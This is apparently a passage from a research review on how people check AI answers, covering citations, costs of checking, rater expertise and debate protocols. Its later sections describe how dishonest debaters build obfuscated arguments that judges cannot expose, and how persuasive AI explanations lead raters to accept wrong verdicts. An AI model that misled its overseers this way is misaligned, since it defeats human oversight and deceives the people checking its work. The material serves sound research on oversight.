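Choosing the sources before the model answers can improve the odds that a quoted source is right. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025) do this in *Verifiable by Design* with a method called Quote-Tuning. Some of the text that language models learn from comes from documents that people have good reason to trust. The researchers built a fast lookup that detects whether a passage appears word for word in those documents. They used it to score answers by how much each one quoted, and trained models to produce answers that quote more. Exact quotation rose by up to 130%, and the answers remained about as good as before.

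GopherCite must find a document before quoting it. A model trained with Quote-Tuning writes from memory, and a lookup then finds which of its words match a trusted document. The rater can learn that the matching words are genuine without opening a page, and those words come from a better-than-average source.

The lookup doesn't test the other steps from quote to claim. The words "migraine days fell by half" could come from a trusted report on another drug, and a model could join two genuine quotes into a sentence that neither document supports. A trusted document can also be out of date. If a new trial of drug D appeared after the developers collected the text, the model may accurately quote an older trial with more favourable results.

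### Sources that the model used

A document can support an answer even if the model didn't rely on it. GopherCite writes its answer before its quote, and Menick and colleagues don't guarantee that the quote reflects why the model gave that answer. The document was in the model's input, so the model may have relied on it, but the quote doesn't prove that it did.

A rater checking one claim can often ignore whether the model consulted a source before answering or found it afterwards, just as the rater can often ignore whether an explanation is faithful. The report on drug D supports the claim equally well in either case.

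Whether the model reads before or after choosing an answer matters more for evidence it did not show. A model that reads the research on drug D first can take contrary trials into account. If it chooses an answer first and then looks for a page that agrees, it will usually find one, since the web contains support for most things people believe. Suppose such a search succeeds for 95% of true claims and 70% of false ones. Finding a supporting page then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.36. The existence of the page is therefore weak evidence, though the rater can still learn a lot from its contents, such as the design of the trial.

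Agnoli and colleagues found hints that Google's summaries may not depend much on the pages they cite. They graded the summaries against lists of points that doctors had written for each question. Summaries with no citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2%. A summary's score was also unrelated to how well its citations supported it. They suggest that Google's model may answer mostly from what it learned in training, or may write the answer and then find citations for it.

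At least part of this result has a simpler explanation. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the summaries lost, and false statements for only 11%. A summary can have a supporting citation for every sentence and still omit a warning, so there was little reason to expect the two measures to correlate. To find out whether the cited pages affect the answers, researchers would have to compare the model's answers with and without access to those pages.

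## How the cost of checking changes what raters do

Confirming that page 6 contains the quote about drug D takes under a minute, while ruling out contrary trials can take months. Which of these checks a rater should make, if any, depends on how much work each one takes and how likely it is to prevent a harmful mistake.

### The parts of a check

Ma divides the work of checking a scientific paper into several parts. Four of them also apply to an AI answer about drug D:

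- Finding the central claim. The answer may run to ten sentences, but the user needs to know whether the drug reduced migraine days.
- Locating the support. The rater has to find the trial report and the right row of its results.
- Recovering the assumptions. The claim may take for granted, for instance, that patients who left the trial early were doing no worse than the rest.
- Testing the link. The rater has to judge whether the figures and the assumptions together establish the claim.

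A page number makes the supporting passage quick to find but does little to speed up the other parts of checking, which can take much longer. In the user study for *Attribution Gradients* (2025), which presents a tool for examining citations, one participant took 47 seconds to read an AI-written answer, open a source and ask a chatbot about it. The same participant took 6.5 minutes to read the results section of one paper.

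Ma argues that it takes a lot of work to check the assumptions in ordinary prose and the links between evidence and claims. Authors know which evidence supports which claim, but they leave out assumptions that would be tedious to list, and they may admit a limitation in one paragraph without repeating it beside the claims it affects. Each reader then has to reconstruct the argument. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", which lists claims, evidence and assumptions separately and marks which of them support or contradict one another. Readers could then check one link at a time. They would still have to check the links, because an author can mark evidence as supporting a claim when it doesn't.

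### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making if the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost:

share of answers that are wrong × share of errors the check catches × cost of accepting a wrong answer > cost of the check

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, accepting a wrong one adds 20 minutes of later work, and a check catches 90% of errors. The check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.90 × 20 = 1.8 minutes, so it is worth doing if it takes one minute but not if it takes three. A check that catches only 30% of errors saves an average of 0.6 minutes, so it is worth doing only if it takes less than 36 seconds.

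A check can also lead a rater to reject right answers. If it does so for 5% of them, and each mistake wastes 5 minutes, the average loss is 0.90 × 0.05 × 5, or about 0.2 minutes. The check is then worth only about 1.6 minutes.

Better models make routine checking less worthwhile. If only 2% of answers are wrong, the original check saves 22 seconds on average. A three-minute check would make sense only if accepting a wrong answer did as much harm as losing nearly three hours, as it easily could with a question about medication.

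Raters can follow this rule and still check too little, because the harm from a mistake may fall on someone else. If a contractor who accepts a wrong answer loses only the equivalent of one minute, through a small risk of a bad review, then checking is worth only about five seconds of the contractor's time, however much the user stands to lose.

Credibility signals also affect how much time a rater thinks a check is worth. If a polished answer leads the rater to expect a 5% chance of error instead of 10%, that time falls from 1.8 minutes to 0.9. This is sensible if polished answers really are wrong half as often, but otherwise the rater will skip checks that were worth making.

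### Mazes with cheap and expensive checks

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested whether people respond to these costs and benefits. Across five experiments, 731 participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

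The first experiment used mazes that were 10, 25 or 50 squares wide. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall. Highlighting the path reduced over-reliance in the large mazes but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. Solving a small maze takes little more effort than following a highlighted path, so the path saves almost no effort. In a large maze, tracing a path is far easier than finding one, and this is when Fok and Weld expect explanations to help.

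In the second experiment, some participants received the path in words ("left, up, right, up") and had to follow it through the maze themselves. In the medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no path. The written directions contained the same information as the highlighting, but in practice only the highlighting helped people check the suggestions. The written directions did not make people more trusting, so they did not work as a credibility signal either.

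A third, smaller experiment made errors as obvious as possible by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Each faced only about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate of accepting them could still be a few percent. Software that can mark an error in this way has already detected it, so it could withdraw the suggestion instead.

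These results are consistent with people deciding whether checking is worth the effort, but they don't prove it, because someone who looked equally hard at every maze would also notice more errors when the path was highlighted. The fourth experiment is better evidence of such a decision because it changed only the reward. Participants received either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. But on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, highlighting the path had more than twice the effect of the larger bonus.

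The fifth experiment measured how much money an explanation was worth to people. They valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case, because every wrong path had a visible flaw and an explanation of a false claim may have none.

### Passages or an AI's explanation

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, an early study of ChatGPT, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared Wikipedia passages with ChatGPT explanations as aids for judging claims. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict, both, or two ChatGPT explanations that argued for opposite verdicts. ChatGPT's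 single explanation gave the right verdict 78% of the time.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 73% of the time with the passages and 74% with the explanation, compared with 59% without help. They took 1.0 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.5 with the passages. The passages came to roughly 1,900 words, which would take most people seven or eight minutes to read in full, so participants must have skimmed them.

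Si and colleagues conclude that reading the passages is more reliable, but the better choice overall depends on how often ChatGPT is wrong. Compared with people who read the passages, people who read the explanation were 8 percentage points more accurate when ChatGPT was right and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. By these figures, explanations lead to more correct verdicts once the model is right more than about 70% of the time. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 95% of the time, they would be correct about 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages, but 95% of the time if they accepted every verdict without reading anything.

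When people overruled a wrong explanation, they had often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then confirmed both facts in it. Giving people the passages as well as the explanation raised their accuracy only from 35% to 43% when the explanation was wrong. With 16 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

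Evidence should therefore be most useful for answers that an AI model is most likely to get wrong. To find such cases among 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Jain and colleagues ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the usable runs agreed. For the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority verdict of human raters. The combined system was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater alone.

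This division of labour puts human time where it is most valuable, because the AI rater was wrong on about 40% of the 280 low-confidence sentences but only about 8% of the others. Given the earlier figures for harm and detection, checking a low-confidence sentence would be worth about seven minutes of human time, and checking any other sentence about 1.4 minutes.

#### Ten conditions

Jain and colleagues then tested whether parts of the AI rater's output could help people with the difficult sentences. They formed ten groups of about 72 people each. One group got no help from the AI. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw the results plus word-for-word quotes the AI had selected from them. Six groups saw combinations that included the AI's reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. The last group saw two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts. Everyone could also search the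 web themselves.

The table shows the results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences. The last column gives the likelihood ratio when agreement between a rater and the AI is used as a test of whether the AI is right.

| What raters saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 1.9 |
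| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 2.2 |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 1.6 |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Their agreement with the AI was therefore weaker evidence that it was right than agreement from people who had no help. The quotes helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

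Search results and quotes were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. But the researchers compared nine forms of help with no help, and with that many comparisons, one can easily look significant by chance. There is much stronger evidence that showing the reasoning and verdict together does harm.

Search results without selected quotes hardly helped, even though people spent longest on them. People were correct 68.7% of the time with these results and 64.9% of the time with the opposing outputs. The group given the opposing outputs may have ignored them, since it had twice as much text to read as any other group.

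Every form of help slowed raters down, and the quotes did so by a lot. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have been visiting the linked pages more often. This is compatible with checking having become easier, because raters have more reason to keep checking if they catch more errors per minute.

Paying for accuracy had less effect than in the mazes. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their sentences right. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, and people who saw the reasoning and verdict relied on wrong verdicts as much as they did without it. This may be because raters who look harder at a highlighted path will find any wall it crosses, but looking harder at a sentence and its quotes may not settle the question.

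#### The effect of practice

Jain and colleagues ran a further round with 264 people, who all saw the search results and quotes, to measure what the quotes could add to the combined system. With their majority verdicts on the 280 sentences, the system's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. But the verdicts used for the 89.3% figure came from the first round, when raters had less practice, so the gain could reflect experience as well as the quotes.

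In a later round, experience seemed to matter more than help. Individual raters without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. The combined system scored 90.3% when raters had no help and 90.5% when they had search results and quotes. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters could presumably find good evidence on their own, so the quotes saved them little effort, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them.

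### Help with other kinds of tasks

The DeepMind system gained from human raters because they were better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on questions about facts, long documents, specialist knowledge and deception. On the 952 questions in the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority verdict of untrained people 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice between them would have scored about 78%. Choosing between them by confidence scored 69.3%, but the study was far too small to show that the 0.4-point gain was real.

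On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, the researchers showed people its two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's preferred answer was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but on the questions the model got wrong, people did no worse with the suggestions than without them. A more cautious reading is that the suggestions did little to expose the model's errors. They were most useful when they reduced the work of checking, for example by narrowing a long text to one idea to look for. On tedious questions, people sometimes used the suggestions to avoid checking altogether. People also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the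 second was right.

In another form of help, the model split each question into an average of nine smaller ones and asked people about those it was unsure of. This makes each check easier, but the smaller questions together have to cover the original one. When the task was to judge whether an AI was behaving deceptively in a conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about the gardening advice. Accuracy did not improve on the deception tasks. It rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions, but each figure comes from at most about 30 questions.

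### How often people open the evidence

Evidence that takes effort to reach often goes unread. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), participants in a question-answering experiment opened at least one linked source only 22–28% of the time. People may open sources even less often outside experiments. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on one of its cited sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots. People engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. Participants' satisfaction stayed high, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

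Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, got very different results by putting the evidence one click away in the same window. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims, each with an AI model's verdict and stated certainty. They had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. For each claim, they could click buttons to open two documents with relevant evidence. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

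The decision rule suggests two reasons for the gap. Clicking a button takes less effort than leaving the page and searching an unfamiliar website. Participants were there to judge whether claims were true, while someone using Google may just want a quick answer and lose little if it is wrong. Warren and colleagues also left out the names of the sources. A familiar name beside a link can satisfy a reader who doesn't open it, but these participants had to open the documents to learn anything from them.

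Seeing an explanation made people less likely to open every document. In the two groups that saw one, 55% and 57% opened them all, compared with 83% of participants who saw none. This made little difference to their decisions. People without an explanation used 72.8% of the AI's right verdicts and 35.5% of its wrong ones, while people with an ordinary explanation used 76.1% and 39.5%. The differences were not statistically significant. The explanations quoted the documents, so they probably contained much of what people would have found by opening them. An explanation that quoted selectively could do more harm, as Warren and colleagues acknowledge.

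### Whether people have to read the evidence for it to help

Evidence could improve people's decisions because they read it, or it could merely make an answer look better supported. If people learn something from the evidence, they should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but if a link only makes answers look trustworthy, they should accept more of both.

Kim and colleagues found the second pattern, even though most people opened no sources. The few who did could account for only part of a large effect. For example, if 60% of people would accept a wrong answer, and a quarter of them open a source that changes their minds, acceptance falls to 45%. Any larger drop would need another cause. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may have responded to the credibility of the linked sites, but a reputable name should also make a wrong answer more convincing. They also attribute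 to Kim and colleagues the suggestion that seeing sources may make people think more carefully.

The sources in that experiment were also better than those a chatbot would usually supply with a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues had selected pages with correct information, so opening one could expose the error.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) gives clearer evidence that the content matters. Its chatbot made claims about data and supported them with citations or computer code. A citation opened a small window showing the steps and results of the analysis. Compared with no support, citations made correct claims seem more accurate and wrong claims seem less accurate. Wrong claims also seemed less accurate with citations than with code, presumably because the window was easier to understand. Support that is too hard to follow does little to help people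 notice errors, as with the written directions through a maze.

Jain and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Long lists of search results did not significantly help raters. The selected quotes had a larger effect, probably because the AI had already located the relevant lines.

But people can read a document without checking the claim it's meant to support. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants treated documents that contained statistics as more credible, although they didn't know who had published them. They had opened the evidence but still judged it partly by a credibility signal. Because everyone in that study could open the documents, we also can't use it to measure how much the documents improved decisions. A direct test would give one group links that open and another group the same links with the pages unavailable. That test still wouldn't measure how checks by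 other readers can make an unopened link good evidence.

### How much work a firm would have to review

For a firm that uses AI for routine work, the total cost of checking is the cost of one check times the number of checks its staff make. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) estimates that number for six tasks typical of daily work at financial firms, such as copying terms from fund documents and reconciling accounts. The estimates come from the outputs of four AI models, not from watching people review them.

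Ahuja assumed that staff review the items with the lowest stated confidence first, and that no more than 1% of items should still be wrong afterwards. If a model states no confidence, staff can't choose which items to review, so they have to review everything. When Ahuja asked the models to cite a passage and state their confidence for each item, the share that needed review fell to 49%. Ahuja set the confidence cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, where the 1% limit held in 17 of 20 combinations of model and task. Having the models check their own work reduced the share to 44%, but the limit held in only 16 of 20 combinations.

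The 100% figure follows largely from the assumption that stated confidence is the only way to choose what to review. Every model copied the fund terms without error, so a firm could reasonably check only a sample of them. Stated confidence was also a poor guide for some tasks, and was almost useless for telling right statements from wrong ones when the models summarised real filings.

The citations played no part in choosing which items to review, but they could make each review faster. Ahuja did not measure how long checks take. If each check takes five minutes, reviewing 49 items instead of 100 cuts the total from 500 minutes to 245, a reduction of 51%. If a citation to the right passage also cuts each check to one minute, the 49 items take 49 minutes, a further reduction of 80%.

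## How the rater's expertise moves the boundary

A citation to the right passage saves a reviewer time only if the reviewer can judge what the passage establishes. A contractor and a neurologist can both find the figures for drug D on page 6 of the trial report. The neurologist will also look for the placebo group unprompted, and may notice that the trial left out patients with the most severe migraines. The neurologist can therefore check more than the contractor can from the same page, even if both have only three minutes.

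### One proof and three readers

In 1847 the French mathematician Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He factored the left side of aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ using a larger system of numbers, then argued that if the factors have nothing in common and multiply to an nth power, each must be an nth power too. This is true of ordinary whole numbers because each breaks down into primes in only one way. For example, 4 and 9 have no common factor, their product is the square 36, and each is a square. But numbers in Lamé's larger system can break down in more than one way, and Ernst Kummer had already shown that this happens when n is 23.

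A layperson can understand the theorem and could use arithmetic to check three numbers that supposedly disproved it, but can't test any line of the proof. The proof's length, its symbols and Lamé's seat in the French Academy of Sciences are all credibility signals for this reader.

A mathematician who works on fluids can also check part of the proof. They can multiply the factors together to confirm that the product is aⁿ + bⁿ, and can follow the algebra from line to line. But they may well accept the faulty step, because it holds for the numbers they normally use.

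A number theorist notices that the proof never shows that numbers in the larger system break down into primes in only one way, which it needs to do. This kind of knowledge is the hardest for other readers to replace, because no line in the proof mentions the missing step.

Suppose both mathematicians would pass 95% of valid proofs, but the one who works on fluids would also pass 70% of invalid ones and the number theorist only 10%. A pass from the fluids specialist should raise 60% confidence to just 67%, while a pass from the number theorist should raise it to 93%, as much as the good test described earlier. The layperson could get the same result after several years of study, so an expert has in effect already spent time that the layperson would still need to spend to check the proof.

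### More time without more expertise

Half an hour of web searching is usually a poor substitute for years of training in a subject. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry designed to be hard to answer with a web search. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, when guessing would have given 25%, even though they could use the web freely and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the subject got 65% right, or 74% after an adjustment for mistakes they later identified.

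These scores also show how well each group could check a claim by working out the answer. Suppose a sender claims that one of the four options is right, and a rater accepts the claim only if they would have chosen that option. A non-expert would accept a true claim 34% of the time and a false one about 22% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An expert would accept a true claim 65% of the time and a false one about 12% of the time, a ratio of 5.6. A sender who picked the most tempting wrong option would probably lower both ratios.

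The gap between experts and non-experts would be smaller for most everyday claims, since GPQA's writers designed its questions to be too hard for non-experts. GPQA also gave people no supporting evidence to check, and a good certificate could have helped them. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, but the best models have since overtaken the experts, so an expert who rates a current model's answer may know less about the question than the model.

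Knowledge also protects people from persuasive arguments, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). When people were unsure of an answer, AI models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths, so being persuaded was no evidence that the model was right. The models had relatively less success with a falsehood when people were already confident of the truth. However, confidence is a poor sign of expertise, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence before hearing any argument were wrong.

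### Experts and laypeople on AI answers

Few studies have asked experts and laypeople to judge the same cited answers, but several show which errors a layperson would miss. In law, a quick search can't expose most citation errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used an AI judge to classify 5,140 citations from 15 models. It found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real legal provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that did not exist. A layperson who checked only that each provision existed would catch about one bad citation in 29. A correct citation would be only 1.04 times as likely to pass this check as a bad one (a likelihood ratio of 1.04).

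Three legal reviewers checked the citations in some of the answers. They agreed with the AI judge 91% of the time, including every time it flagged a citation as wrong or invented. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for the weakest model.

Legal answers can also read well while getting the law wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions in the written test, yet the examiners found the style and language exceptionally good. A reader who could judge only the language would have had good reason to be impressed.

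In biomedicine, a layperson can catch the most obvious mismatches between a claim and the paper cited for it. For *OpenBioRQ* (2026), an author with no clinical training read the titles and abstracts of 50 cited papers and marked six as the wrong paper for the claim. One was an environmental chemistry paper that a model had cited for a claim about myeloma, a blood cancer. Two AI judges each flagged five of those six, but one also flagged 13 papers that the author had accepted, and the other flagged 6. Only experts could settle these disagreements, and they have not yet done so.

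In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator compared physicians' answers to 70 medication questions with a chatbot's. All three preferred the physicians' answer at least 97% of the time. They found factual errors in 45.7%, 32.9% and 55.7% of the chatbot's answers respectively, and often disagreed about which answers contained them. Choosing the better answer seems to require less expertise than finding factual errors, at least when one answer is much better. However, the evaluators differed in more than training, and the study did not test answers with citations.

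Experts sometimes give higher ratings than other raters. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in inflammatory bowel disease gave answers from people and ChatGPT-4 an average of 4.32 out of 5, while other clinicians gave them 3.95. If the answers were good, the higher ratings are desirable, because expertise should help a rater confirm right answers as well as catch wrong ones.

Experts who can check a citation may not do so. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten scientific experts set out to check the citations in AI answers. The others found bad ones only by accident. Experts who read the evidence can be stricter than an AI judge. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 AI researchers assessed 80 claims alongside excerpts from the cited sources. They agreed with an AI judge 69% of the time on whether the sources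 fully supported the claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the AI judge accepted support that the researchers found incomplete.

### A critic who points to one flaw

A rater must be satisfied with every step to accept a proof, but needs to find only one bad step to reject it. A critic who points out that step can therefore save a less expert rater most of the work. After Lamé spoke, the mathematician Joseph Liouville pointed out that the proof assumed that numbers in the larger system break down into primes in only one way, which left the listeners with only that assumption to consider.

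A critic could even show them why the assumption needs a proof. In a system that includes the square root of −5, the number 6 breaks down in two ways:

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5)

Anyone who remembers school algebra can multiply out the last pair and get 1 + 5. Showing that none of the four factors breaks down further takes more work, but a mathematician from another field can do it. The example shows that nobody should accept Lamé's step without an argument, though it doesn't prove that the step fails, because it comes from a different system.

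*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how an exchange can narrow a dispute in the same way. One AI model writes a large change to a program, and another objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function's steps, and the second disputes one that depends on shared code. They end up disagreeing only about which version of that code is installed, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

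The critic may also be wrong, so the rater has to check the objection. If the rater only notes that a critic objected, the objection is a credibility signal. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model answer a programming or logic problem, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was right. They compared this with a version in which the first model defended its answer without a critic. Adding the critic helped when the judge checked the objection, but not when the judge only noted that the critic had objected.

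The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that counts right and wrong answers equally. Judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. The critic made no clear difference in the other two, where it was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge did much less of its own checking when it had a critique. Because both problems occurred together, and in only two combinations, the experiment can't show which mattered more. A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

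### Debates with verified quotes

In several earlier experiments, two debaters argued for different answers to a question about a story, before a judge who had not read it. The debaters could read and quote from the story, which was usually science fiction of about 5,000 words.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers, with the whole story available to skim. Some also saw short passages that writers had picked to support each answer, and others saw both the passages and the writers' arguments. The passages made people more accurate, but the arguments didn't, and people did best with the passages alone. Because the two arguments did not respond to each other, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer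 Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. People still did about equally well with and without the arguments.

In later experiments, judges could not see the story, but they saw the debaters' exact quotes marked as verified. They could therefore trust that the quoted words were in the story, but had to rely on the debaters to find the right quotes. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited mainly members of a university debate team. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters. Both studies compared debate with advice from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

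| Experiment | Debaters or adviser | Judges | Right after a debate | Right with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI model | 76% | 54% |

Khan's human judges were right 60% of the time without help, and the AI judge was right 48% of the time. The judges in the human debates saw about 3.5% of the story on average.

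An opponent helps mainly by producing the quotes that a dishonest adviser leaves out. In 52% of the mistakes judges made with a human adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In 46% of the mistakes judges made in debates, the honest debater hadn't used important evidence from the story. GPT-4 was also a poor debater, and over a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated quotes it had already given. Its weak debating probably explains why debate didn't help in the second row of the table but did help when Khan and colleagues used stronger debaters. They also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

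Khan and colleagues also found that quotes helped an AI judge more than arguments did. The judge was most accurate when debaters gave only quotes, less accurate when they gave both quotes and arguments, and least accurate when they gave only arguments.

A successor paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), tested an AI judge on hard questions. The judge was right on 56.7% of them with one adviser, 62.0% with two opposing advisers who did not respond to each other, and 65.7% after a debate. More than half of the gain from debate therefore came from hearing both sides rather than from the exchange between them.

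All of these judges had the expertise to answer the questions but lacked access to the story. A verified quote from a chemistry paper would help a layperson much less, because the layperson might not understand it or know what else the paper should have reported. Debate also seems to help less when judges lack skill rather than information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested weaker AI judges that could see all the information and, according to Elasky and colleagues' summary, found small gains or none.

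### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of a human judge. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer. Both debaters knew the argument contained an error, but neither could find it, so the honest debater couldn't point it out to the judge. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

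For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. The honest debater knows from a Miller–Rabin test that it is composite, but can't find the factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true. The honest debater has to challenge one and can only guess which is false. The dishonest debater then divides the challenged range into ten smaller ones, and the process repeats. After three rounds of guessing, the claim in dispute has a 99.9% chance of being true.

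A judge would see almost the same debate if the long argument were correct and a dishonest critic insisted that it must have an error somewhere. Every step is right if the argument is correct, and nearly every step is right if it is flawed, so a few checks can't distinguish the two cases. (In this example, the honest debater could explain the primality test. Barnes and Christiano use the number only as an illustration, and found no similarly easy solution for their physics questions.) Rewriting the argument as a probabilistically checkable proof would spread the error out, but that works only for fully formal arguments.

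Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find any error, or robust enough to hold despite a few errors. Much of what experts know can't be put into an argument that meets either condition. After years of working on similar problems, a physicist may have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer, yet be unable to write a reasonably short argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

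### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the error. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how likely they are to be true together. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller subclaims until a person can judge the last one directly. In each round, the prover gains only by being right about the direction of the error, and gains more when the error is larger.

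In the example, the estimator gives each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor, but a 0% chance that all ten are empty. The prover can't tell which range contains the factor and will usually pick an empty one. The correct probability for an empty range is 100%, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. The estimate rises to 99% in the next round and 99.9% in the round after that. The prover has very little to gain, even though the estimator never located the factor.

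Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this for any dishonest prover, on average across questions, using somewhat more computing power than the prover. For an honest prover to win, it must also be able to answer correctly any subclaim that may come up, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change the conclusion only slightly.

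An argument with ten steps that must all be right is not very stable. The estimator can defeat it by rating every step 90% likely and claiming that exactly one is wrong. With 1,000 steps, ratings of 99.9% are enough. A claim that most studies find a drug effective is more stable if two thirds of them do. To overturn it, the estimator has to claim that about a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, however many there are. That lowers their average rating to 75%, which gives an honest prover a much larger error to expose.

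The prover loses if every argument it can find for a true claim is unstable, so the method gives up some completeness to protect soundness. It also assumes that people judge the final subclaims correctly, and each round can include only a few subclaims because the estimator's work grows so fast with their number. These results are theorems, and nobody yet knows how closely AI models would follow the winning strategies after training.

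The proof illustrates why specialists are hard to replace. An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now coauthors of the paper.

### Sending fewer invalid proofs to experts

AI models can now write proofs far faster than experts can read them. Some proofs come with a version in Lean that a computer can check, but many don't. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) developed a filter for proofs without a Lean version. It is designed to reject as many invalid proofs as possible before an expert sees them, while rejecting no more than a set share of valid ones, such as 5%.

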